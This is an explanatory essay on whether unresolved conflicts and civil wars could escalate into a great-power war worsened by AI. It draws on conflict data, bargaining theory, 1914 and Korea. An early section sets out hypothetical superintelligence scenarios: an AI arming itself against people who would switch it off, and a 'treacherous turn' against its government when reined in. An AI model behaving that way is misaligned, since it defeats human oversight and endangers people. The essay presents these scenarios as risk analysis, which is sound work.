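# Unresolved wars and civil wars as possible causes of a global war involving AI

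## What is the claim, and which conflicts does it concern?

Some researchers who study catastrophic risks argue that unsettled wars and disputes could grow into a war between the most powerful states, and that artificial intelligence (AI) would make such a war more likely or more destructive. They mean border disputes, wars that stopped without a peace treaty, and civil wars in which foreign governments take sides. They propose peace-building, meaning work to end wars and keep them from restarting, as one way to reduce the danger. The argument connects two mostly separate fields. Peace researchers have counted and compared wars for decades, mostly without considering AI, while people who worry about advanced AI tend to write about states racing to build it and much less about conflicts such as those in Kashmir and Sudan.

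The claim comes from John Draper, whom Elias Carayannis later joined as co-author. *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (Draper, 2020) proposed a treaty under which states would end their existing wars with each other, both "hot" wars with fighting and "cold" wars without it. They would also end their civil wars, because these might prove to be flashpoints, disputes that could set off a future global conflict. Draper's examples of flashpoints are Kashmir, which nuclear-armed India and Pakistan both claim; the Korean peninsula; and the civil war then under way in Syria, which involved Iran, Israel, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Draper also mentions the South China Sea as a possible trigger in a new cold war between the United States and China.

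For most of these places, Draper gives a reason to worry, such as nuclear weapons or the number of foreign states involved, but does not trace how fighting there would spread into a war between great powers. Most of the paper concerns what a superintelligent AI might do in a war and why states might sign a treaty. Testing the claim requires an explanation of how the fighting would spread, and the best material for that comes from research on ordinary wars.

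### ASI-enabled and ASI-directed war

The AI in Draper's argument is an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical system that would far exceed human ability in nearly every field. Draper distinguishes two ways an ASI could take part in a war.

In an ASI-enabled war, a government uses the ASI to fight for global dominance or to keep it. The ASI might plan campaigns, break into an enemy's computer networks, or design and direct nuclear and biological weapons. Draper calls this an external risk because the aggression comes from the people who command the ASI.

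In an ASI-directed war, the ASI fights on its own behalf. Draper takes the reasoning from Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, who argued in 2018 that any AI whose goals cover the whole Earth, or have no time limit, will face rivals. Those rivals could be states, other AI systems or people who want to switch it off. The AI must be able to defeat them to reach its goals, so on this view even a system with benevolent final goals would arm itself before pursuing them. The argument is most persuasive for a system with unlimited goals. Draper thinks a system with modest goals would also arm itself once it faced armed competitors, but that is much harder to establish.

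Draper describes how an ASI-enabled war could also turn into an ASI-directed one. In this scenario, engineers build a system with goals meant to benefit everyone. Politicians then have those goals rewritten to serve one country, and the hasty change damages both the system's safeguards and its trust in its makers. The ASI fights for its government for a while, but turns against it when the government tries to rein it in. Writers on AI risk call this last step a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong.

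Draper also worries that if AI abilities grow slowly, armed forces may use a "young" ASI before it can predict the results of its own actions. The death toll could then be very high even if the system were trying to keep it low.

Other writers divide the subject in much the same way. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, distinguishes AI that people use to wage more powerful wars, or that contributes to military escalation, from AI that escapes human control. The first danger does not require a superintelligence. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that armed forces now routinely use AI-assisted targeting, autonomous weapons and drone swarms. Researchers can therefore test a weaker form of the claim by studying whether AI that militaries already have or could soon adopt makes leaders quicker to strike or crises harder to stop. Such findings are relevant to ASI-enabled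 war but reveal little about ASI-directed war, which would depend on the goals of a machine that does not exist.

### Four steps

In either form the claim has four steps:

1. A conflict stays unresolved. The parties have not settled what they fought or quarrelled over, whether or not anyone is still shooting.
2. Great powers enter it, with troops, with weapons and money, or with a promise to defend one side.
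3. Fighting between the great powers grows from an incident into a war.
4. AI raises the chance, or the damage, at one of these steps.

AI is last in the list, but it could affect events at earlier stages. A government with cheap autonomous weapons might be more willing to intervene abroad because fewer of its own soldiers would die. Software that speeds up decisions might leave two presidents less time to talk after a clash at sea. Or AI might make a war worse without changing how likely it is.

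Peace-building addresses the first two steps. A settlement resolves the dispute, and a ceasefire with peacekeepers may give outside powers less reason to intervene. Once great powers are fighting each other, different tools are useful, such as hotlines, crisis diplomacy and arms control.

Suppose the world has *N* unresolved conflicts, a share *p* of them draw in great powers on opposite sides during a decade, and a share *q* of those grow into a great-power war. The expected number of such wars per decade is then *N* × *p* × *q*. With invented figures of 60 for *N*, one in twenty for *p* and one in fifty for *q*, the result is 0.06. If AI doubled *q*, the result would rise to 0.12. Settling half the conflicts would bring it back to 0.06, but only if those conflicts were as likely as the rest to lead to a great-power war. Thirty peace agreements in places where no great power has a stake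 would leave the figure at 0.12, though they would do a great deal of good in other ways.

The formula also leaves out great-power wars that begin without any old dispute. Draper discusses one, a nuclear strike by a state that fears a rival is about to complete an ASI, and calls it pre-emptive. If the rival is not about to attack, "preventive" is more exact, because the attacker strikes now expecting to be weaker later.

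### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State-based conflict | Armed fighting over government or territory, with a state on at least one side, that causes at least 25 battle deaths in a year | Nigeria's government against Boko Haram |
| Interstate conflict | A state-based conflict between two or more states | India and Pakistan in 2025 |
| Civil war | A large armed conflict between a government and an organised group inside its own country | Sudan since 2023 |
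| Internationalised civil war | A civil war in which another state sends troops to fight on one side or more | Syria after Russian forces joined in 2015 |
| Unresolved conflict | A dispute, with or without current fighting, whose parties have not settled what they fought or quarrelled over | North and South Korea |
| Great power | A state able to project military force far beyond its region; chiefly the United States, China and Russia | The United States |
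| Flashpoint | A dispute from which a wider war could start | Kashmir |
| Escalation | An increase in the violence, the area or the number of parties of a conflict | The border dispute between Thailand and Cambodia, which became a war in 2025 |
| Preventive war | A war begun now because the attacker expects to be weaker later | An attack on a rival's ASI project years before its completion |
| Risk factor | Something that makes other catastrophes more likely, whether or not it is one itself | A war that ends cooperation on AI safety |
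| Peace-building | Work to end wars and keep them from restarting, including mediation, peacekeeping, settlements and rebuilding institutions | United Nations peacekeepers in Cyprus |

The 1953 armistice stopped the fighting in Korea, but no peace treaty followed, so the war has never legally ended. In Sudan, the army and a paramilitary force, the Rapid Support Forces, have been fighting since 2023, and both have outside backers. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is accused of arming the Rapid Support Forces, but denies it.

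Whether such backing makes a civil war "internationalised" depends on the definition. Under the most widely used rule, set out in the *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026), a foreign state becomes a party only if it sends troops in active support of one side. Weapons, money and intelligence do not count. The Escola de Cultura de Pau, a peace research centre in Barcelona, also considers logistical and military support from other states. The narrow rule is easier to apply consistently, but two great powers could arm opposite sides of a civil war for years without either appearing in the data as a party.

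### The conflicts of 2025

The codebook belongs to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a project at Uppsala University in Sweden with records back to 1946. The university's *UCDP* announcement reports 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, more than in any earlier year on record. Thirteen of them reached 1,000 battle deaths, the programme's threshold for a war, which was the highest number of wars since 1992. Eight of the 65 were conflicts between states, up from two in 2023. In 2020, Draper described peace between states as nearly universal and said a treaty would merely make it formal. Most states are still not fighting anyone, but that description is less accurate than it was in 2020.

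OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) lists the eight:

- Russia and Ukraine
- Iran and Israel
- India and Pakistan
- Thailand and Cambodia
- Afghanistan and Pakistan
- Israel and Syria
- Israel and Yemen
- the United States and the United Kingdom against Yemen's Houthis, in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden

UCDP treats whoever controls the capital as the government, so the last entry counts the Houthis, who hold Sanaa, as Yemen's government, although most accounts describe them as rebels. Great powers took part in at least two of the eight conflicts, Russia in Ukraine and the United States in the Red Sea. No two great powers fought each other in any of the eight.

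The other 57 were conflicts inside states, many of them far too small to be called civil wars. The most important figure for the claim is how many of the 57 involved foreign troops, but the Uppsala announcement does not give it. In 2018, foreign troops fought in 18 of the 50 conflicts inside states that the programme recorded, and the number has probably not fallen since. In Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2025), the analyst Shawn Davies said that states' active support for armed groups in other countries had become more common over the past decade, though such support need not include troops. Siri Aas Rustad of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), which publishes a yearly overview of the Uppsala data, also spoke of "more internationalized conflicts" in PRIO's press release on 2025.

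About 244,600 people died in organised violence that year. Some reports mislabel this total, including Rustad (2026) in *Conflict Trends*, which gives it as roughly 245,000 "battle-related deaths" although figures in the same summary show that it includes other kinds of deaths. About 76,500 of the dead were victims of deliberate attacks on civilians, most of them in Sudan. Another 14,500 or so died in fights between groups with no government involved, such as Mexican drug cartels. That leaves some 153,000 battle deaths in state-based conflicts, of which 94,700 were in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Battle deaths include civilians killed in the bombing of a city, so not all of the 153,000 were soldiers.

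### What a count of conflicts cannot show

The counts of 65 conflicts and of eight between states are a poor guide to how close the world is to a great-power war. A dispute enters the data only when people die in it, so the eight do not include Korea or the dispute between China and Taiwan, where great powers already have armies, plans and promises in place. The Heidelberg institute HIIK (2026) does include disputes without violence, and found 138 of them in 2025.

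Pettersson explains that because the threshold of 25 deaths applies to each calendar year, a conflict that kills 30 people between June and September enters the data, but one that kills 30 between November and February may not. Every conflict above the threshold counts as one, so the conflict between Thailand and Cambodia counts as much as the war between Russia and Ukraine.

The institutes also disagree with each other. HIIK counts 28 wars in 2025 and UCDP counts 13, because they define war differently. PRIO, using UCDP data, reports that total deaths rose from 188,000 in 2024 to about 245,000 in 2025, whereas SIPRI reports a slight fall, from 249,000 to 238,000. A rise or fall in a single year is weak evidence about the risk of something as rare as a great-power war.

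The rise from two interstate conflicts to eight also exaggerates the number of separate dangers. Four of the eight belong to one regional confrontation around Israel, Iran and Yemen, with the United States involved. The eight conflicts therefore create fewer independent chances of a great-power war than eight unrelated ones would. But linked conflicts may spread more easily, and Rustad thinks they significantly raise the risk of wider regional wars. It is unclear from the count which effect is larger.

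Death tolls are no better a guide to which wars could become global. Davies, Pettersson and Öberg (2023), in *Organized violence 1989–2022, and the return of conflict between states*, found that deaths from organised violence rose from 120,000 in 2021 to 237,000 in 2022. The war in Ukraine and the war between Ethiopia's government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front drove the increase. In Ukraine, Russia was fighting a neighbour that other nuclear-armed states were supplying with weapons, whereas no great power sent troops to Tigray. Distinguishing between such wars requires knowing which great powers support each side, what they have promised and how much they would risk to keep those promises.

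## How do unresolved conflicts and civil wars draw in great powers?

Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so there is nearly always a settlement that would leave both better off than fighting. Many disputes stay unresolved anyway, for reasons that also help explain why outside powers join in. The political scientist James Fearon set out those reasons in a simple bargaining model in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

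### Why disputes stay unsettled

Suppose A and B both want a territory worth 1. If they fight, A takes all of it with probability *p*, and otherwise B does. Whoever wins, the war does damage worth *a* to A and *b* to B. On average, war is therefore worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. A prefers a peaceful division if its share is larger than *p* − *a*, and B prefers one if A's share is smaller than *p* + *b*. Both prefer peace if A's share is between those two values.

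With *p* = 0.6, *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.15, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B, so both gain from any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75. The range is as wide as the two costs added together, so it exists whenever war has any cost. Fearon measures the costs relative to the value of what the sides are fighting over. If a government cares intensely about a province, its cost of war in the model is low even if it expects heavy casualties, and the range of acceptable deals shrinks.

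A dispute can go unsettled for decades without war if the current division stays within the range both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose a ceasefire line gives A 0.55 of the territory, which neither side likes but both accept. Then a foreign government starts arming A, raising A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.75. The range moves to between 0.65 and 0.9, so A would now rather fight than keep its 0.55. B could still avoid a war by giving up more land, but the two sides would have to bargain again, and the bargaining may fail.

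One reason for failure is that governments know things about their own strength and resolve that their opponents do not. Suppose A and B dispute some land, and A knows the odds of victory but is unsure how much a war would hurt B. A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the harm to B would equal 0.15 of the land's value and a 20 per cent chance that it would equal only 0.05. B would accept a demand for 0.65 of the land in either case, but would fight over a demand for 0.75 if the harm were only 0.05. If war is worth 0.5 to A, the higher demand is worth 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70 on average, compared with 0.65 for the lower one. A calculating A therefore makes the higher demand and runs a one-in-five risk of war.

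B cannot convince A just by announcing that it would fight, because a weaker B would announce the same thing. It has to do something dangerous enough that a bluffing government would avoid it, such as mobilising its army or stationing troops abroad.

Japan and Russia went to war in 1904 over Korea and Manchuria after a failure of this kind. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to compromise. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's, but Japanese leaders could not prove their strength without revealing how they planned to use it.

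Uncertainty about its resolve can also draw a great power into a war where it has little directly at stake. If its leaders think giving way in one place will persuade other governments that they would give way everywhere, they may see fighting as less damaging than conceding. Fearon notes that scholars sometimes explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way.

Bargaining can fail even between governments that know everything about each other, because no higher authority will enforce the deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose government A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if government B does. A then needs at least 0.65 of the territory to refrain from attacking, while B needs A to have no more than 0.60, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that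 a first-strike advantage this large has caused wars by itself, but a smaller one still narrows the range of divisions both sides would accept and makes misjudgements more dangerous.

A version of this problem also arises in civil wars, because a rebel army that hands in its weapons can no longer punish the government for breaking the agreement. It arises too in rivalries where one state is growing stronger and cannot credibly promise to restrain itself later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* extends this case to a state close to building an ASI.

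Fearon is less convinced that some stakes are impossible to divide. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a quarrel over which prince should have the Spanish throne. In principle, the candidates could have taken turns, or one side could have paid the other. Domestic politics and national feeling usually rule out such solutions, more than the nature of the stakes does. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are another problem of trust. Two states could settle the ownership of a holy city by drawing lots, for example, but the loser would have no reason to honour the result.

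The model treats each state as a single rational decision-maker. It leaves out leaders who misjudge how damaging a war would be and leaders who gain from wars in which other people die, though Fearon thinks such leaders matter a great deal in practice. The model also explains why wars are possible much better than it predicts them. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that trying to explain why one crisis ended in war and a similar one did not is like trying to explain why a coin came up heads. If that is right, researchers may be able to estimate how often disputes lead to war but will struggle to predict which ones will.

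### Do old disputes breed wars?

Most statistical work on this question uses records of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. In *War and Peace in International Rivalry* (2000), Paul Diehl and Gary Goertz grouped the disputes of 1816 to 1992 by pair of states. They called a relationship an enduring rivalry if it included at least six disputes over at least 20 years. Only about one relationship in 20 qualified, but these contained roughly half the period's wars. Nearly 60 per cent of the enduring rivalries included at least one war, against about 16 per cent of the relationships with only one or two disputes.

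These figures show where wars happen more clearly than why. Even if every dispute carried the same one-in-six risk of war, a pair of states with six disputes would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one war, so the difference does not by itself prove that repeated disputes become more dangerous. It does show that a small number of identifiable relationships account for much of the danger, which helps anyone deciding where to send mediators. Later data by Goertz, Diehl and colleagues, which Our World in Data publishes, show that rivalries declined between 1900 and 2015.

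In John Vasquez's "steps-to-war" explanation of why some disputes get worse, states quarrel over territory and respond by arming and finding allies, which frightens the other side into doing the same. Repeated confrontations make both sides more hostile, until one confrontation ends in war. In *The Steps to War*, Senese and Vasquez (2008) tested the idea on disputes from 1816 to 2001 and found that war became more likely as territorial claims, alliances, rivalry and arms races combined.

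Senese and Vasquez found that a territorial claim makes disputes more common and makes each dispute more likely to become a war. They tested whether this was only because neighbours have more opportunities to fight, and found that sharing a border also makes disputes more common but makes each one less likely to become a war. Vasquez and Henehan (2001), in *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992*, had already found that territorial disputes were more likely to lead to war than disputes over policies or regimes.

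In *The Probability of War, 1816-1992*, Vasquez found that the chance of war rose with each added step toward war, but that outside alliances seemed to have the smallest effect. Such alliances are the step most likely to connect a local dispute to a great power, so this is mild evidence against the claim that local disputes readily spread. However, the study measured whether the original pair of states went to war, and an alliance might greatly enlarge a war even if it did little to start it.

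In a review of *The Steps to War*, Slantchev doubts that the research shows cause and effect. Governments arm and look for allies when they expect to fight, so an arms race before a war may be a failed attempt to prevent it. Aggressive nationalist leaders may want a war and use a territorial claim as the pretext. One of the book's tests also ignores the order of events, so it treats a pair of states that armed and then fought the same as a pair that fought, then armed, and then settled a dispute peacefully.

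The pattern was clearest before 1945. An earlier analysis of the years 1946 to 1992 gave the theory only partial support. In that period, the risk of war fell again after many disputes, as if the rivals had settled into a routine of confrontation short of war. These years are the most relevant to a future war between great powers because great powers had nuclear weapons by then.

### How civil wars cause disputes between states

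The case for cause and effect is stronger for civil wars. *Fighting at Home, Fighting Abroad* (Gleditsch, Salehyan and Schultz, 2008) examines pairs of states after 1945 that were neighbours or included at least one major power. A new militarised dispute began between the two states in 4.3 per cent of years when either had a civil war, compared with 2.1 per cent of years when neither did. With two alternative lists of civil wars, the rate in civil-war years was about one and a half times and two and a half times the rate in other years.

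Gleditsch and colleagues found that a civil war raised the probability of a dispute between two countries by 50 to 80 per cent, after controlling for borders, democracy, relative strength, alliances, trade and other factors. They included these controls because countries that have civil wars might also be more likely to quarrel with their neighbours. The effect remained when they compared each pair of countries only with itself in other years, which removes the influence of anything constant, such as geography. Their estimates imply that a civil war raised the odds of a dispute by roughly 60 to 90 per cent.

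The study also predicted each dispute from civil war in the previous year, to reduce the chance of mistaking effect for cause. Conflict between states could plausibly contribute to civil war too. *International Conflict Involvement, Domestic Repression, and the Escalation of Civil Conflict* argues that a state with its army abroad has less force available at home, which gives insurgents an opening. That would not explain away the finding, but it would mean that civil wars and wars between states can each contribute to the other.

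To learn how civil wars lead to disputes, Gleditsch and colleagues read news reports and other records on more than 400 cases in which the two had coincided:

| What the dispute was about | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| A foreign state used force to help the rebels | 16% |
| The government fighting the civil war struck at rebels abroad, or at the state that hosted them | 20% |
| The fighting spilled over by accident, or a neighbour tried to keep it out | 7% |
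| Two outside states clashed while backing opposite sides of another country's civil war | 6% |
| The dispute concerned a smaller civil war in one of the two states | 3% |
| The dispute concerned something else | 48% |

Some governments help foreign rebels to weaken a rival cheaply or to replace a regime they dislike. Others have different reasons. Pakistan supports Kashmiri militants because it claims Kashmir itself, and Sudan backed the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda mainly because Uganda was backing rebels in southern Sudan. Governments may provide only money and weapons, but they sometimes go on to send troops. Libya supported rebels in Chad from the mid-1960s and sent its own troops to join them in the late 1970s.

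Cross-border pursuit usually begins when rebels take refuge in a neighbouring country. Myanmar's army has followed Karen rebels into Thailand many times and has sometimes fought Thai troops there. A government may also attack the host country to make it stop sheltering the rebels, as Rwanda and Uganda did in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 1998.

Refugees can lead to a dispute that nobody intended. In 2000 Tanzania fortified its border to keep out refugees and rebels from Burundi, and the troop movements alone counted as a militarised dispute. One aim of the American intervention in Haiti in 1993 and 1994 was to stop people from fleeing to the United States.

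Nearly half of the international disputes that occurred during civil wars had nothing to do with the war. These unrelated disputes were about as common as disputes between pairs of states without a civil war. The pairs with a civil war had about 150 more disputes than they would have had at that rate, which matched the number that came from intervention, pursuit and spillover. This is good evidence that fighting in civil wars causes international disputes, and that ending the wars would prevent some of them.

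The study is much weaker evidence about great-power war, because a dispute in its data can be a single threat, and most disputes never become wars. The route that matters most for the claim is a clash between two outside powers on opposite sides of a civil war, but the study included such a clash only if one of the two powers happened to have a civil war of its own. The 6 per cent in the table is therefore almost no guide to how common these clashes are. A great power can also enter a war gradually, as in Vietnam. The fighting in South Vietnam began as a civil war, and the main historical dataset reclassifies it as a war between states only from February 1965, after American forces had built up there.

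### How a Balkan dispute became a world war in 1914

Statistics about pairs of states are little help in explaining how a third or fourth country joins a war. Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia in 1914, and within about a week five great powers were at war. The two countries had quarrelled for years over the South Slavs under Austrian rule, especially in Bosnia, which Austria-Hungary had annexed in 1908. On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austrian throne, in Sarajevo. Officers in Serbian military intelligence had helped arm Princip and his fellow plotters.

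Austrian leaders wanted to crush Serbia but feared that Russia would defend it. On 5 and 6 July 1914, German leaders promised to support Austria even if that meant war with Russia. If they had refused, the crisis would probably have stopped there, because Austria could not face Russia alone. German leaders had urged Austria to show restraint during a Balkan crisis only a year earlier.

Austria sent Serbia a harsh ultimatum on 23 July, rejected a reply that accepted most of it, and declared war on 28 July. The German emperor, Wilhelm II, thought the reply removed any reason for war. He suggested that Austrian troops occupy Belgrade, just across the border, and stop there during negotiations. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, made a similar proposal. Halting in Belgrade would have given Austria a visible success while letting Serbia survive, as Russia wanted. But Austrian leaders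 would not accept it, and German leaders did not press them until the night of 29 July.

By then, warnings had failed in the way Fearon's model predicts. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that an attack on Serbia would be unacceptable to Russia. German officials had already discounted such warnings. On 18 July their foreign secretary had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hid how far Germany was backing Austria because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. Partly for that reason, Grey may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July. An earlier one might have worked, though the British cabinet was too divided to authorise much.

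Mobilisation then shortened the time for diplomacy. The tsar ordered general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from Wilhelm, and ordered it again the next day. This threatened Germany's war plan, which was to defeat France during the weeks it assumed Russia would need to assemble its army. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. Wilhelm asked that day whether the army could march only east. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, said it could not, since the staff had stopped preparing a separate eastern plan in 1913. Germany declared war on France on 3 August and invaded Belgium the next day. Britain, which had guaranteed Belgian neutrality in an 1839 treaty, then entered the war.

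A German plan for war in the east alone would have given Wilhelm a real choice on 1 August. Slower Russian mobilisation would have given the mediators a few more days. But leaders still made the decisions. No treaty required Russia to fight for Serbia or Britain to fight for France, and Italy stayed out despite its alliance with Germany and Austria. Fearon also points out that European leaders did not worry much about the advantage of striking first until late in the crisis, and that they kept weighing it against the political damage of appearing to start the war.

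Historians still disagree about how far anyone wanted a general war in 1914. Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders did. If he was right, a settlement between Austria and Serbia would have removed the occasion for war but not the motive. If most governments were gambling on a limited success, a settlement might have prevented the war altogether.

### How a war for Korea became a war between China and the United States

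Korea in 1950 had two governments, each claiming to be the only lawful one. The United States and the Soviet Union had divided the country at the 38th parallel in 1945, when they took control of it from Japan. By the end of 1948 Syngman Rhee governed the South and Kim Il Sung the North. Both wanted to reunite the country, by force if necessary, and their troops were fighting along the border in 1949.

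North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, could not invade South Korea without Soviet help. Joseph Stalin refused in 1949 but agreed in early 1950, provided that Mao Zedong, who had just won China's civil war, also agreed. Most American troops had left the South by then. In January 1950 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, described a defence line in the Pacific that did not include Korea, although historians disagree about how much this influenced Stalin. A firm American promise to defend the South, or another Soviet refusal, could well have prevented the invasion of 25 June. North Korea, like Austria-Hungary in 1914, waited for a powerful patron's consent before it attacked.

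President Harry Truman sent air and naval forces within days of the invasion and ground troops by the end of June. By then, the United States could have kept its troops out only by letting the North win. Korea was of limited value to the United States, but Truman and his advisers feared that accepting the invasion would encourage others elsewhere. The United Nations Security Council was able to back the defence of the South because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings.

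China's entry was easier to avoid. On 15 September the American commander, Douglas MacArthur, landed troops at Inchon, far behind the front, and the North Korean army collapsed. Within two weeks, American and allied forces had recovered most of the South, which was their original aim. They could have stopped at the 38th parallel, but Truman allowed MacArthur to advance beyond it and destroy the northern army.

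On 3 October the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, warned through the Indian ambassador that China would enter the war if American troops crossed the parallel. Many American officials thought he was bluffing. A large and visible army on the border would have been more convincing, but China would then have lost the advantage of surprise. Chinese troops began secretly crossing the Yalu River on 19 October. In 1904 Japan had faced the same choice between deterring an enemy and surprising it.

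The last opportunity to avoid full-scale fighting between China and the United States in Korea came in November 1950. Chinese units attacked American and South Korean troops and then withdrew into the mountains for almost three weeks. British officials proposed a buffer zone south of the Yalu to keep American troops away from the Chinese border. MacArthur instead launched a new offensive on 24 November. Chinese forces counter-attacked in large numbers the next day and drove the allied armies back into the South. Chinese and American troops fought until the armistice of 1953, although both sides kept the war within Korea.

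An American halt at the 38th parallel might not have kept China out. In *China's Road to the Korean War* (1994), Chen Jian used Chinese sources to argue that Mao leaned towards intervention well before American troops crossed the parallel. Chinese leaders also had reason to distrust any American assurance, because a promise made in October would not restrain an American army that had reached the Yalu by December. Even so, a halt would have removed the most urgent reason for intervention without much harm to the original American aim.

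### Inadvertent escalation

The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb less than a year before the Korean War began. The growth of nuclear arsenals created another way for a war to escalate. Barry Posen argued in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) that conventional attacks could threaten an opponent's nuclear forces even if the attacker didn't intend to. The opponent might then use its nuclear weapons, or prepare to, for fear of losing them.

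Posen's best-known example is the Barents Sea, north of Norway and Russia. In a war in Europe, NATO would have needed to protect Atlantic shipping from Soviet attack submarines. One obvious way was to sail north and sink those submarines near their bases. But the Soviet Union kept many of its nuclear missile submarines in the same waters, and NATO crews could not always tell the two kinds apart. Soviet leaders might have lost missile submarines one after another without knowing whether NATO was sinking them by mistake or preparing a nuclear attack.

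Air attacks posed a similar problem. NATO pilots would have bombed Soviet radars and air defences to protect themselves, but the same radars helped warn of a nuclear strike. Soviet leaders could have responded by moving their missiles, putting them on higher alert or letting local commanders fire them. NATO might have mistaken any of these for preparations to attack. In terms of Fearon's model, each side would have come to see a larger advantage in striking first during the war, which would have made it harder to agree on a way to end it.

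This differs from a technical accident, in which a weapon or warning system malfunctions. It also differs from a deliberate nuclear threat, since nobody intends to put the other side's nuclear forces at risk. Posen thought it likely for reasons that apply to many armed forces: officers tend to prefer attacking to waiting, governments see their own attacks as defensive, and leaders in a war often do not know exactly what their forces are hitting.

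No conventional attack has led to the use of nuclear weapons, so the evidence on this kind of escalation comes from war plans, exercises and near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, on 27 October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The Americans did not know the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain, who had lost contact with Moscow, ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo before other officers calmed him.

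The danger depends heavily on the size and layout of an arsenal. A country with hundreds of well-hidden missiles can lose a few without fearing for the rest, but one that has a small arsenal, or keeps nuclear and conventional missiles at the same bases, has more reason to panic. Some American planning in the 1980s complicates Posen's argument, because the navy openly intended to hunt Soviet missile submarines to put pressure on Moscow, so escalation after such attacks would have followed from a deliberate policy. Political leaders can reduce the risk by ruling out certain targets, but they need to know which radars, bases and submarines serve nuclear forces, and sparing those targets may lead to heavier losses among their own troops.

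## Why do most local wars stay local?

Of the hundreds of state-based conflicts since 1945, at most one became a sustained war between great powers. That was the Korean War, which counts only if China, poor and just out of its own civil war, was already a great power in 1950. Chinese and Soviet troops fought deadly clashes on their border in 1969, but the fighting ended that year. If unresolved conflicts often led to global war, the past eight decades should have produced more than one sustained war between great powers.

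Many of the conflicts are weak evidence either way, because no great power cared much who won. The wars in which great powers did care are stronger evidence for the objection. In Vietnam, China and the Soviet Union supplied the army that American troops were fighting, and in Afghanistan the United States supplied rebels who were fighting Soviet troops. Rival powers armed opposite sides in Angola, and American and Russian forces operated a few kilometres apart in Syria. None of these wars became a war between the outside powers, and researchers have proposed several explanations.

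### The cost of a nuclear war

One explanation is that nuclear weapons make a direct war between states that have them too destructive to be worth fighting. In the first example from Fearon's bargaining model, A had a 0.6 chance of winning a territory worth 1, and war would do 0.1 of damage to A and 0.15 to B. Suppose both now have nuclear weapons and think any war between them has a one-in-twenty chance of a nuclear exchange that would do each of them damage worth 20 times the territory. That adds 1 to each side's expected losses. War is then worth −0.5 to A and −0.75 to B, so either would do better to hand over the whole territory than to fight for it.

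It is hard to prove that nuclear deterrence kept the peace between the great powers. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so there is almost no period of post-war rivalry without nuclear weapons to compare against. In 1950, only the United States had usable nuclear weapons, yet North Korea still invaded the South, and China, which had no bomb, attacked American troops later that year.

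Nuclear-armed states have seldom fought each other. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, lists three cases of serious, deadly fighting between them: the Chinese-Soviet clashes of 1969, the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan, and those two countries' fighting in May 2025. Clary leaves out the brawls of 2020 in which more than twenty Indian and Chinese soldiers died, because nobody fired a gun. The list also omits the air war over Korea, in which Soviet and American pilots shot at each other for two years.

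### Secret participation

Soviet pilots in the Korean War flew from bases in China, in aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings. Arbitter's *Book Review* (2020) of Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018) recounts that American officials knew the pilots were Soviet and helped keep the secret. Carson wanted to explain why a government would conceal its enemy's part in a war.

Most local wars stay local because governments fear escalation, according to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*. If American newspapers had reported in 1951 that Russians were killing American airmen over Korea, many voters and politicians would have demanded attacks on Soviet bases, and Truman would have had to choose between a wider war and looking weak. Secrecy spared both governments that pressure. To preserve it, Soviet commanders kept their pilots away from the sea and from enemy-held ground, where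 the Americans might have captured one. The Americans could infer from these restrictions that the Soviet government probably wanted to keep the war limited.

Carson calls this collusion, although Lawfare's review explains that it was mostly tacit: each side saw what the other was hiding and chose not to expose it. Other major powers almost always detect a covert intervention, according to a short notice of the book in Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today* (2018). The secrecy therefore depends on hiding the intervention from the public, since the rival government usually knows about it.

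Carson's Cold War cases (Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan) all stayed limited, so they show how secrecy can help contain a war but not how often it fails. Leaders as wary as Truman and Stalin might also have found another way to avoid a wider war.

### Enough aid to avoid defeat

Most outside powers send weapons and money instead of pilots. In *Wars Without End*, Anderson (2025) examines "competitive intervention", in which different foreign states give military aid to the government and the rebels at the same time. Each backer wants its side to win, but a large increase in aid might provoke its rival to send troops or more aid of its own. An earlier thesis, *Competitive intervention and its consequences for civil wars* (2016), found that such backers often care more about "not losing" than about winning.

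In Afghanistan in the 1980s, for example, the rebels' foreign backers limited and disguised their help. For years the United States gave the rebels mainly Soviet-designed weapons, which hid where they came from, and it held back its own best anti-aircraft missiles until 1986. Pakistan, which passed the weapons on, feared a Soviet attack if it helped the rebels too much. Its ruler, Zia ul-Haq, spoke of keeping the pot at the right temperature without letting it boil over.

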